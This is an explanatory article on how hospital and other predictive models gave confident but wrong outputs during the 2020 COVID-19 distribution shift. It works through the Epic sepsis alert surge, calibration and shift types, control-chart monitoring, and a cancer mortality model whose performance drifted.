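# Confident failures of deployed models in the COVID-19 shock of 2020, and what monitoring registered

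## What changed in early 2020 and how to date a model failure

A predictive model is a program that uses an organisation's data about a case to calculate a number, usually the probability of some outcome. By 2020 hospitals used such models to identify patients at risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), banks used them to score borrowers and flag suspicious payments, and retailers and electricity companies used them to forecast demand. Developers build these models from past records, so the quality of the predictions depends on how closely new cases resemble those records. The COVID-19 pandemic weakened that resemblance within weeks. Many models still returned firm predictions, because an ordinary predictive model has no mechanism for making its output less definite when conditions change.

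A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Some models lost very little accuracy in 2020 even though their inputs changed a great deal, so a shift alone does not show that a model failed. Anyone judging a case has to establish separately whether the data changed, whether the predictions got worse, and when someone could have known.

### From inputs to an action

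X denotes the inputs of a case, such as a patient's age, temperature and means of arrival, and Y denotes the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The model computes a score s(X), which in the simplest design estimates P(Y=1|X), the probability of the outcome given those inputs. The organisation chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an action such as an alert to a nurse or a blocked payment. For example, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts of a widely used sepsis model at a threshold of 6 on that model's scale. The alert rate is the share of cases that a model flags in a period.

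An alert threshold mostly reflects how harmful each kind of error is. A hospital may want an alert at a probability of 10%, because a missed case is worse than a wasted trip to the bedside. Confidence instead measures how far the predicted probability is from the point where no outcome is favored, which is 0.5 when there are two outcomes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) measures confidence as the highest probability the model assigns to any outcome. With two outcomes, this equals 0.5 + |s(X) − 0.5|, where s(X) is the predicted probability, so both measures rank cases identically, and a prediction of 0.03 is as confident as one of 0.97.

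Some organisations add a second rule, confidence-based routing, which sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. Raising the cut-off sends more cases to people and normally leaves fewer errors among the rest. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970 and separates two reasons for withholding a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if cases with the same inputs have different outcomes, or if the model has learned the wrong relationship for such inputs. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. Checking the model's output can catch ambiguity, but catching novelty usually takes a separate comparison with the training data, because a model may well return a probability of 0.97 for an unfamiliar patient. If that prediction is wrong, it is a confident error, meaning one made with confidence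 too high to trigger review.

### Four measures on one table

A real sepsis model supplies the numbers. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, and gives percentages at an alert threshold of 25. They imply these counts, to within rounding:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
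| Flagged | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 650 of 4,482, or 14.5%, which is about six false alerts for each true one.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. Across the table's 32.4 million or so such pairs, knowing only which patients were above the threshold would give an AUROC of 0.75, with ties counted as half. The study's AUROC is higher, at 0.86, because the full scores also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups.

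A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the cases given a 20% probability, one in five should turn out positive. If the predicted probabilities for the 4,482 flagged patients had averaged 30%, we would expect about 1,345 cases of sepsis. There were 650, so the model would be badly calibrated for that group even if it ranked patients well.

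These measures respond differently when conditions change. If the number of sepsis cases among the same 31,951 stays doubled, while sensitivity and the false-alert rate among patients without sepsis stayed the same, positive predictive value would rise from 14.5% to 26% with no improvement in the model. Something similar happened at Southampton General Hospital in England, where Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients the hospital will admit. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Its average precision (positive predictive value averaged over thresholds) rose because a larger share of the patients who still came needed admission, so a manager watching only that measure would have concluded that the model was improving.

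### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, define the kinds of shift from the two equivalent ways of factorising it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for given inputs, P(Y) is how often the outcome occurs overall, and P(X|Y) is what cases with the same outcome look like.

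Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In Southampton, fewer people walked in and fewer came with wounds, so the remaining patients were older and sicker. If patients of a given age with given vital signs were as likely to be admitted as before, this was only covariate shift. A model can still become less accurate under covariate shift, because the new mix may contain more of the patients whose admissions it always predicted poorly. Duckworth and colleagues could not determine whether this explained their model's loss of accuracy or whether the link between inputs and admission had changed.

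Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with an epidemic, in which a cough points to pneumonia more often than before although pneumonia looks the same. Influenza went the other way in 2020. Olsen, Azziz-Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Decreased Influenza Activity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that the median weekly share of US specimens testing positive fell from 19.34% between the end of September and February to 0.33% between March and mid-May. Bayes' rule shows what that does to a model:

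P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)]

In an invented example, a set of symptoms is four times as common among tested patients with influenza as among those without it. A tested patient with these symptoms has a 49% probability of influenza at the winter rate. At the spring rate the probability falls to 1.3%, but a model built on winter data would still return 49%.

The influenza case involves more than label shift. COVID-19 patients had similar symptoms and joined the group without influenza, so P(X|Y=0) must have changed too. Laboratories also received 61% fewer specimens, so the mix of people being tested probably changed.

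Concept shift means that the same inputs now go with a different probability of the outcome. Label shift also has this effect, as the calculation above shows, but the two can be distinguished by P(X|Y), which changes only under concept shift. Fever is the standard example from 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Patients without bacterial sepsis now often had a fever caused by a virus.

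Usage of these terms varies. Dolin, Li and colleagues reserve "concept drift" for cases in which the mix of inputs stays fixed (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025), a condition that hardly any system met in 2020. Tasche notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a form of shift that covers both (*Factorizable joint shift revisited*, 2026). The pure types are still useful as hypotheses because each implies a different repair.

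All three definitions assume that the recorded outcome is the true outcome. Often a rule derives the record, R, from the real event, Y, and that rule can change. Outcome redefinition is such a change. It alters P(R|Y), so the same record no longer means the same thing. During the pandemic, a US relief law, the CARES Act, had this effect on credit files. The National Consumer Law Center's *Enforcing CARES Act Credit Reporting Protections* explains that a borrower who was up to date when payment relief began, and who kept to its terms, had to appear as current. The problem predates 2020. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe how new US billing codes raised recorded severe sepsis 2.8-fold almost at once, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. The fall suggests that hospitals had begun to record milder cases as severe sepsis.

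Published taxonomies cover changes in how outcomes are defined. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls changes in class definitions "annotation shift", and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts changed outcome definitions as concept shift. Grouping redefined outcomes with genuine concept shift hides a practical difference. After a genuine concept shift, the remedy is to measure accuracy on fresh outcomes and retrain. If the outcome has been redefined, accuracy on fresh outcomes may look better or worse only because the definition changed, and a retrained model learns the new recording rule.

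### Why the spring of 2020 was not ordinary drift

Models also degrade in normal times. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues gives the example of heart-disease risk scores, which slowly lost calibration. Researchers attribute this largely to the growing use of statins. A slow change with one main cause leaves time to collect outcomes, recalibrate and check the result.

In 2020 the changes took days or weeks. The Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* reports that pandemic products filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February. More than 20% of US influenza tests were positive from mid-December 2019 to 7 March 2020. The share fell to 2.3% by the week of 22 March and stayed below 1% from the week of 5 April. *Abrupt termination of the 2019/20 influenza season following preventive measures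 against COVID-19* reports that the share of positive samples in Denmark, Norway and Sweden dropped below 1% within three to six weeks of the season's peak, compared with more than ten weeks in earlier seasons.

The change also happened nearly everywhere. Olsen and colleagues counted 51 positive influenza tests among 83,307 in Australia, Chile and South Africa from April to July 2020, compared with 24,512 among 178,690 in the same months of the three previous years. Hospitals normally judge an unusual month against the month before or a neighbouring hospital, but neither offered a stable baseline.

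These changes happened at the same time. Southampton's emergency department saw a different mix of patients and a higher admission rate, and its staff recorded vital signs more often. Its record system at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". After the category was added, a model from before the pandemic could only treat it as missing information. A correction built for one kind of shift can fail when several kinds occur together. For example, rescaling probabilities to a new outcome rate is valid only if cases with a given outcome still have the same characteristics as before.

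### Five dates

Each case in what follows turns on five dates:

| Date | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| The shift begins | Inputs or outcomes leave their usual range in the model's own data |
| Errors begin | Accuracy, recomputed once outcomes arrive, drops by more than a set tolerance |
| A signal crosses its limit | A tracked quantity passes a limit that somebody fixed in advance |
| A person notices | The earliest dated report that the predictions are wrong |
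| The organisation acts | It pauses, overrides, adjusts or retrains the model |

Public events are poor substitutes for the first date, because a proclamation is not an input to the model and sources can disagree about when it was made. Olsen and colleagues place the US declaration of a national emergency on 1 March 2020, while *Impact of COVID-19 outbreaks and interventions on influenza* gives 13 March. Twelve days is a large discrepancy when a case depends on a difference of weeks.

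The second date is usually the hardest to establish because of label delay, the wait between making a prediction and learning the true outcome. Dolin and colleagues note that outcomes in medicine are often late, costly or missing. They also insist on testing separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance, with the tolerated loss stated beforehand. Without separate tests, it is easy to mistake the date the data changed for the date the model failed.

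Lead time is the interval from the third date, when the signal crosses its limit, to the fourth, when someone first notices the errors. If an alert rate passes its limit on 20 March and nurses complain on 27 March, the lead time is seven days. If the nurses complain on 13 March, it is minus seven days, and the hospital's staff already knew about the errors when the signal crossed its limit. A positive lead time is of little use if nobody was looking at the signal, so the record should also include the fifth date.

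In the Southampton study, Duckworth and colleagues ran the model on past records. Patient behaviour was visibly different in March 2020, but the weekly AUROC showed no statistically significant loss in the first weeks of the pandemic. A small but significant loss appeared only later. On this evidence, errors lagged behind the shift, though the lag is uncertain because fewer patients came and small losses are hard to detect in small samples. No staff relied on the model, so nobody could notice an error or act on one, and the case has no lead time.

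### Grading the evidence

Evidence for these dates comes in three grades. The best is a signal logged at the time against a limit set in advance. Such logs are rare even now. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The second grade is a signal that researchers reconstructed later from stored data. The weakest is an organisation's statement without data. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) is an example of this weakest grade. About 35% of the 26 banks in its August 2020 survey reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance. This is good evidence that the problem was widespread and that some banks had noticed it by August, but it does not give a more precise date. The Bank also warns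 that the figures do not show how much the effects mattered.

Before treating a reconstructed signal as evidence, a researcher also needs to know its false-alarm rate in ordinary months. The researcher already knows that something happened in March 2020 and can choose, from many candidates, a quantity and a limit that pick out March. If a team tracks 20 independent inputs, each with a 5% chance of crossing its limit in an ordinary week, at least one will cross in 64% of ordinary weeks. Finding one that crossed in mid-March is therefore weak evidence that a model was failing. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between how often the signal crosses its limit when a model is failing and how often it does so when nothing is wrong.

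A monitoring signal can respond to a real change and still raise a false alarm about the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure noise. If its distribution shifts, a statistical drift test will correctly report a change, though the model's predictions are no worse. The same problem arose in Southampton, where Duckworth and colleagues tracked how heavily each input weighed in the model's predictions. The weight of respiration rate peaked in March 2020, but it had also peaked from December 2019, probably because of the influenza season, while the model's AUROC was stable. The measure may be a useful indicator of respiratory illness in the city, but as a warning of model failure, the December peak was a false alarm.

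A short quiet stretch before the pandemic is also not enough to show that a signal rarely gives false alarms. If a signal stayed within its limit for eight ordinary weeks, and the weeks are independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31% a week at the 95% confidence level. A full quiet year lowers that upper bound to about 6% and also includes a winter.

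## Judging a surge of alerts: a sepsis model in 24 US hospitals

A sepsis model produces more alerts when it makes more mistakes or when more of its patients are seriously ill. In the spring of 2020, both may have happened at once. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good case for working out which explanation fits, because researchers counted its weekly alerts in 24 US hospitals, and one of them, the University of Michigan's hospital, switched the alerts off during the surge.

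### The model before the pandemic

Epic Systems makes electronic health record software. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

s(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

"Penalised" means that the training procedure keeps a weight small unless the data strongly support a larger one. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes using fixed weights, so if an input loses its connection with sepsis, the model still adds the same amount to the score for it.

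Scores run from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who heads the committee that oversees such models at Michigan, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan alerted staff on its inpatient wards at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. If the scores were calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours. Many false alerts are therefore expected by design, and they are evidence of failure only if there are more of them than the scores imply.

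The scores were not well calibrated and did not rank patients well. Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers tested the model on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%) although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a positive predictive value of 12%, so about seven alerts in eight were false. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

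Part of that gap comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though he says its analysis was not wrong. Epic objected to the threshold, telling Healthcare IT News that a low one suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Aquino, writing in the pathology magazine *CAP Today*, cites an Epic report in which positive predictive value rose from 16% at a threshold of 4 to 50% at a threshold of 40.

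Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the source of the worked table of alerts above, reports that external tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The claim that the model failed in 2020 therefore requires evidence of a decline from a low and uneven starting point.

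### The surge

For the 24-hospital study, Wong and colleagues collected scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case, which starts at day 0. At every hospital, they counted one alert per patient for each day the score reached the threshold of 6. This makes the hospitals comparable, but the counts are not the alerts that nurses actually received, since each hospital had its own settings.

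The figures are daily values for each week, pooled across all the hospitals. The last column shows alerts divided by patients, with one more decimal place than the published percentages.

| Week starting at day | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 10,302 | 881 | 8.6% |
| −49 | 10,105 | 863 | 8.5% |
| −42 | 10,183 | 899 | 8.8% |
| −35 | 10,364 | 936 | 9.0% |
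| −28 | 10,245 | 983 | 9.6% |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| −14 | 10,001 | 956 | 9.6% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Wong and colleagues compare the week at day −21 with the week at day 21. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The alert rate went from 9% to 21%.

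Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the absence of many relatively healthy patients would by itself raise the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients had been ones with alerts, the same 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14.4%. The observed rate was 20.5%, so the cancellations can account for less than half of the increase. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who scored higher than February's patients had. Most of these alerts appeared late. Daily alerts rose by 321 between the weeks at day 14 and day 21, while the number of patients hardly changed.

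The increase varied by hospital. Larger hospitals generally saw a higher share of patients with alerts, and smaller ones varied more. At Michigan, nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable", and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation.

That timing is easy to confuse because the publications came much later, in July and November 2021. An account that has Michigan discovering the problem months into the pandemic contradicts the dates in Wong and colleagues' paper. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* wrongly attributes the pandemic explanation to the accuracy study, whose data come from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 67% of cases before the pandemic, so that figure does not measure how COVID-19 affected it.

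### Two explanations for the same alerts

Finlayson and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the Michigan alerts "spurious". They blame both the altered link between fever and bacterial sepsis and changes in patients' demographic characteristics. The demographic change is covariate shift, which may not harm a model's performance, while the altered link is concept shift and makes the model's weight for fever wrong.

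The letter gives no data for either claim, but its account is first-hand, since Singh, who co-wrote it, chaired the committee that made the decision. He also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, which appeared four months later and is more cautious. Wong and colleagues write in the study that dataset shift "could" have caused the increase in alerting, but that cancelled surgery and sicker remaining patients can also explain it. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

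Some of the apparent disagreement is about what "dataset shift" means. Both papers define it as a loss of performance caused by a mismatch in the data, so using the term in their sense implies that the model got worse. If the term means only that the data changed, nobody disputes that there was a shift at Michigan, but whether the model performed worse remains an open question.

The alerts were spurious only if patients with a given score were less likely to have sepsis than patients with the same score a few months earlier. Sicker patients could fully explain the surge only if that probability stayed about the same while more patients reached high scores, in which case true and false alerts would both have risen by roughly 43%. The total number of alerts could have risen either way, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

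The nurses' complaints are also compatible with both explanations. If the positive predictive value before the pandemic was roughly 12%, as it was in 2018 and 2019, the 953 daily alerts would have included about 114 true ones and 839 false ones. If it had stayed at 12% during the surge, there would have been about 1,199 false alerts a day. If every additional alert had been false, there would have been about 1,249. The difference is 50 alerts a day across 24 hospitals, or about two per hospital, which is too few for a nurse to notice. The 12% was measured per hospitalisation at one hospital, so these numbers are only rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. When most alerts are already false, a surge feels almost the same whether or not the model has deteriorated.

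The complaints were still a good reason to act, since nurses who can't respond to every alert may stop responding to any. But they are evidence about workload, and only weak evidence about the model's accuracy.

### Bacterial infection in COVID-19 patients

Infection data indirectly support Finlayson and colleagues' account. COVID-19 patients rarely had bacterial infections as well; if they often had, fever would have remained a reasonable sign of bacterial sepsis. Nori, Cowman and colleagues (2020), in *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients*, found bacterial or fungal coinfections in 152 of 4,267 patients (3.6%) admitted in New York between 1 March and 18 April 2020. Cultures typically turned positive only after six to seven days, so some of these infections may well have started in the hospital. The *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health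 emergencies* gives a rate of 3.1% to 5.5% for bacterial coinfection at admission.

These percentages cover all hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Patients with a sepsis alert were presumably sicker, and more of them may have had a bacterial infection. Still, a model that classified their fever and other symptoms as signs of bacterial sepsis would have been wrong about most of them.

But sepsis is not always bacterial, and COVID-19 can itself cause it, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* points out. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, a figure that Wong and colleagues take from a study of another Epic score, the Deterioration Index. An alert for a patient whose lungs were failing because of the virus may therefore have been correct for sepsis, though not for bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues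 add that many hospitals built their response to sepsis around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have led staff to give unsuitable treatment. Retraining the model would not help in that situation, because the error is in the response to the alert.

The definition matters even more to anyone measuring accuracy afterwards. Researchers usually identify sepsis in stored records by an automated rule. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, use the Sepsis-3 rule. It requires a patient's score on a scale of organ failure to worsen by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, whether or not anyone found bacteria.

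In early 2020, clinicians gave antibiotics to most COVID-19 patients as a precaution. The SHEA statement cites studies in which 60% to 100% received them on or shortly after admission. A patient with viral pneumonia, failing lungs, a negative culture and two doses of antibiotics therefore counts as a sepsis case under the rule. In a hypothetical group of 100 COVID-19 patients with alerts, 4 have a bacterial infection and 60 meet the automated rule. The positive predictive value is then 4% for bacterial sepsis and 60% for recorded sepsis. A researcher using the rule might conclude that the model had improved, even though the patients nurses were alerted to almost never had a bacterial infection.

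*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) finds that the measured accuracy of the model's second version varies substantially with the definition of sepsis.

The antibiotics could also have affected the scores directly. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the model's first version used antibiotics as predictors, and give this as a possible reason for its poor performance. Normally, a doctor who orders antibiotics suspects a bacterial infection, so the order is evidence of one. Once doctors gave antibiotics to most COVID-19 patients, the order was much weaker evidence, but the model's weight for it was fixed. This change in prescribing may have caused some of the surge, but nobody has published a breakdown of the 2020 alerts by input that would show how much.

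### Studies that measured accuracy

*Pediatric Emergency Department Sepsis Screening Tool Accuracy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* comes closest to the missing comparison, although it concerns children and a much simpler tool. The alert in this 2022 study used fixed criteria for inflammation, such as abnormal temperature and heart rate, with no trained model behind them. The researchers compared 59,335 emergency visits before the pandemic with 51,990 during it:

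| | Before | During | During, COVID-19 negative | During, COVID-19 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with an alert | 7.0% | 6.1% | – | – |
| Sensitivity | 74.1% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 60% |
| Specificity | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 4.1% | – | – |

Overall, the alert performed as well during the pandemic as before it, but it did worse among children with COVID-19. Its false-alert rate, the share of patients without sepsis whom it wrongly flagged (100% minus specificity), was 12.7% for these children, compared with 5.8% for those who tested negative.

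This is hard to see in the overall figures because children with COVID-19 made up only about 3% of visits, an estimate derived from the three specificities. If half the patients had been COVID-19 positive, as could happen on an adult ward in April 2020, the same two rates would have produced false alerts for about 9% of patients without sepsis. The lower sensitivity deserves less weight because the published percentages imply only about ten COVID-19-positive children with septic shock, so one or two cases would change it substantially.

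This lends some support to Finlayson and colleagues, since fever and a fast heartbeat were evidently poorer signs of sepsis in patients with the virus. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for the Epic model, which used different inputs and was applied to adults. Children with COVID-19 may also simply have been sicker than the other children, which would raise the false-alert rate without any change in what the signs meant.

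The closest evidence on the Epic model itself compares hospitals rather than time periods. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

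Even if the patients were sicker, the model could also have become less accurate. In the spring of 2020, ordinary hospitals lost their healthier patients and came to resemble the hospitals where the model did badly, so covariate shift alone could have reduced its accuracy. However, a difference between hospitals does not prove that the same thing happens within one hospital over time, and the study has no pre-pandemic period for comparison.

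Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the first version again at four health systems, with data from 2023 to 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14% at a threshold that caught 60% of cases. Weak performance was evidently not limited to the pandemic. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

A hospital could have reviewed charts to settle the question for its own wards. Clinicians would read the records of patients who had alerts before or during the surge, without knowing the scores, and note separately whether each patient had a bacterial infection and whether the patient had sepsis from any cause. The hospital could then compare patients with similar scores from the two periods to see whether bacterial infection or sepsis had become more or less common among them.

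The number of charts a hospital would need to review depends on how far positive predictive value fell. If all the additional alerts were false and the number of true ones stayed the same, it would fall from 12% to 8.4%. Detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 1,100 charts from each period, which is hardly feasible in the middle of an emergency. Detecting a fall from 12% to 4% takes about 180 per period. A hospital could therefore have detected a collapse in the model's performance within days, but not a smaller decline.

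Such a review is also difficult because clinicians who respond to an alert may prevent the outcome it predicted, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes. The record then shows a patient who never developed sepsis, and a useful alert looks false. This problem goes away while alerts are paused, provided that the software continues to calculate scores in the background.

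### A control chart on the published table

A control chart is a simple way to check whether monitoring could have detected the surge before the nurses did. It tracks a quantity over time against a limit calculated from a period in which nothing was wrong, often the average plus three standard deviations. Wong and colleagues published no such limits, so the following calculation is new. It uses their table, with the eight weeks before day 0 as the baseline.

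For the alert rate, the baseline average is 9.03% and the standard deviation is 0.43 percentage points:

limit = 9.03 + 3 × 0.43 ≈ 10.3%

For daily alerts, the average is 920.6 and the standard deviation is 42.2:

limit = 920.6 + 3 × 42.2 ≈ 1,047

The alert rate crosses its limit in the week at day 7, when it reaches 10.6%. The raw count crosses two weeks later, in the week at day 21, with 1,363 alerts. That date is arbitrary, because the count missed its limit by only five alerts in the week at day 14. Whether to divide by seven or eight when calculating the standard deviation is a matter of convention, and dividing by eight lowers the limit to 1,039, so the count crosses a week earlier.

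A weekly figure is complete only at the end of the week, so the alert rate would have been available on day 14 and the raw count on day 28. If day 0 is the date of Michigan's first COVID-19 hospitalisation, Michigan paused its alerts between day 21 and day 28. On these figures, the alert rate would have given one to two weeks' warning before the pause, and the raw count would have given none.

That is not a lead time, because nurses complained before the pause. Neither paper gives the date of the first complaint. If it came in the second week, the alert rate's lead time was about zero.

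This chart would probably work less well at a single hospital, because the table pools 24 hospitals and pooling smooths out chance variation. The average hospital in the study had about 425 patients. At a hospital that size with an alert rate of 9%, a three-standard-deviation limit based on chance variation alone would fall between 10.6% and 13.2%, depending on how much the same patients trigger alerts day after day. A rate of 10.6% might well have gone unnoticed there. The following week's rate of 15.2% would have crossed the limit, and that figure would have been available on day 21, about when Michigan acted.

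The false-alarm rate is also unknown. None of the eight baseline weeks could have crossed the limit of three standard deviations, because no value in a set of eight can lie more than 2.47 standard deviations above the set's average. If ordinary weeks are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm with a limit estimated from only eight weeks is about 1.3% a week, roughly ten times the 0.13% that people usually associate with three standard deviations. The limit was also chosen in hindsight, and the table covers a single winter, so it can't show whether a bad influenza season would cross the limit too.

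The most serious objection is that the early crossing had little to do with the model. In the week at day 7 the model produced 911 alerts a day, ten fewer than its average before the pandemic. The alert rate rose only because the number of patients had fallen. A chart of patient numbers, which uses no output from the model, would have raised the alarm a week earlier. In the week of day 0 there were 9,830 patients, below the chart's lower limit of 9,854, calculated in the same way as the limit for the alert rate.

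## Finding errors that raise no alarm: hospital and population risk scores

The nurses at Michigan complained because they were getting too many sepsis alerts. When a model gives a sick patient a low score, it sends no alert that could prompt a complaint. This error was a particular risk in 2020 for models that estimate patients' health partly from how much care they have recently received, because many people stopped seeing their doctors.

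### How missed care lowers a score

A model that predicts death or hospitalisation takes most of its inputs from the patient's health record, such as diagnoses, test results, visits and earlier admissions. An entry is made only when somebody sees the patient. In ordinary times, patients with few recent entries are usually fairly healthy, so a model trained on their records learns to associate gaps with low risk. If a patient with cancer then skips a blood test for fear of infection, the record has the same gap as a healthy person's, and the model returns a similarly low score. This is concept shift, because the relationship between gaps and risk has changed even if the disease itself has not.

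The treatment of missing values can make this worse. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US public health system for veterans, estimates the probability that a veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) lists an unknown pulse in the same input category as a pulse of 60 to 90, and an unknown blood pressure in the same category as readings of 110 to 140. A veteran whom nobody has examined therefore scores the same on these inputs as one with normal readings.

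The effect of missed care also builds up slowly. A model that uses the past six months of data will still include a January blood test in June, so the record of a patient who stopped going for tests in March may look normal for months.

### A cancer model that prompts conversations

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics had used since January 2019. The model predicts whether an outpatient will die within 180 days. If the predicted risk is at least 10%, the clinician gets a prompt to consider talking with the patient about their prognosis and wishes. A patient whose score is too low may miss that conversation, and the clinician has no reason to suspect that a prompt is missing.

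The researchers analysed 237,336 visits from 2019 and 2020. They compared the period before March 2020 with June to December 2020 and left out the spring as a transition:

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Deaths within 180 days | 7.4% | 6.4% |
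| Sensitivity, first visit of each patient | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity, random visit of each patient | 71.5% | 59.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first-visit sensitivities are 55.8% to 61.9% and 36.8% to 47.8%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Missing tests sharply lowered individual scores. In the later period, visits with recent tests had an average predicted risk of 14%, while visits without them averaged 1.5%, a confident prediction of low risk. Half of the visits without tests scored between 1.2% and 1.4%, so the model barely distinguished between these patients, and hardly any of them could have reached 10%.

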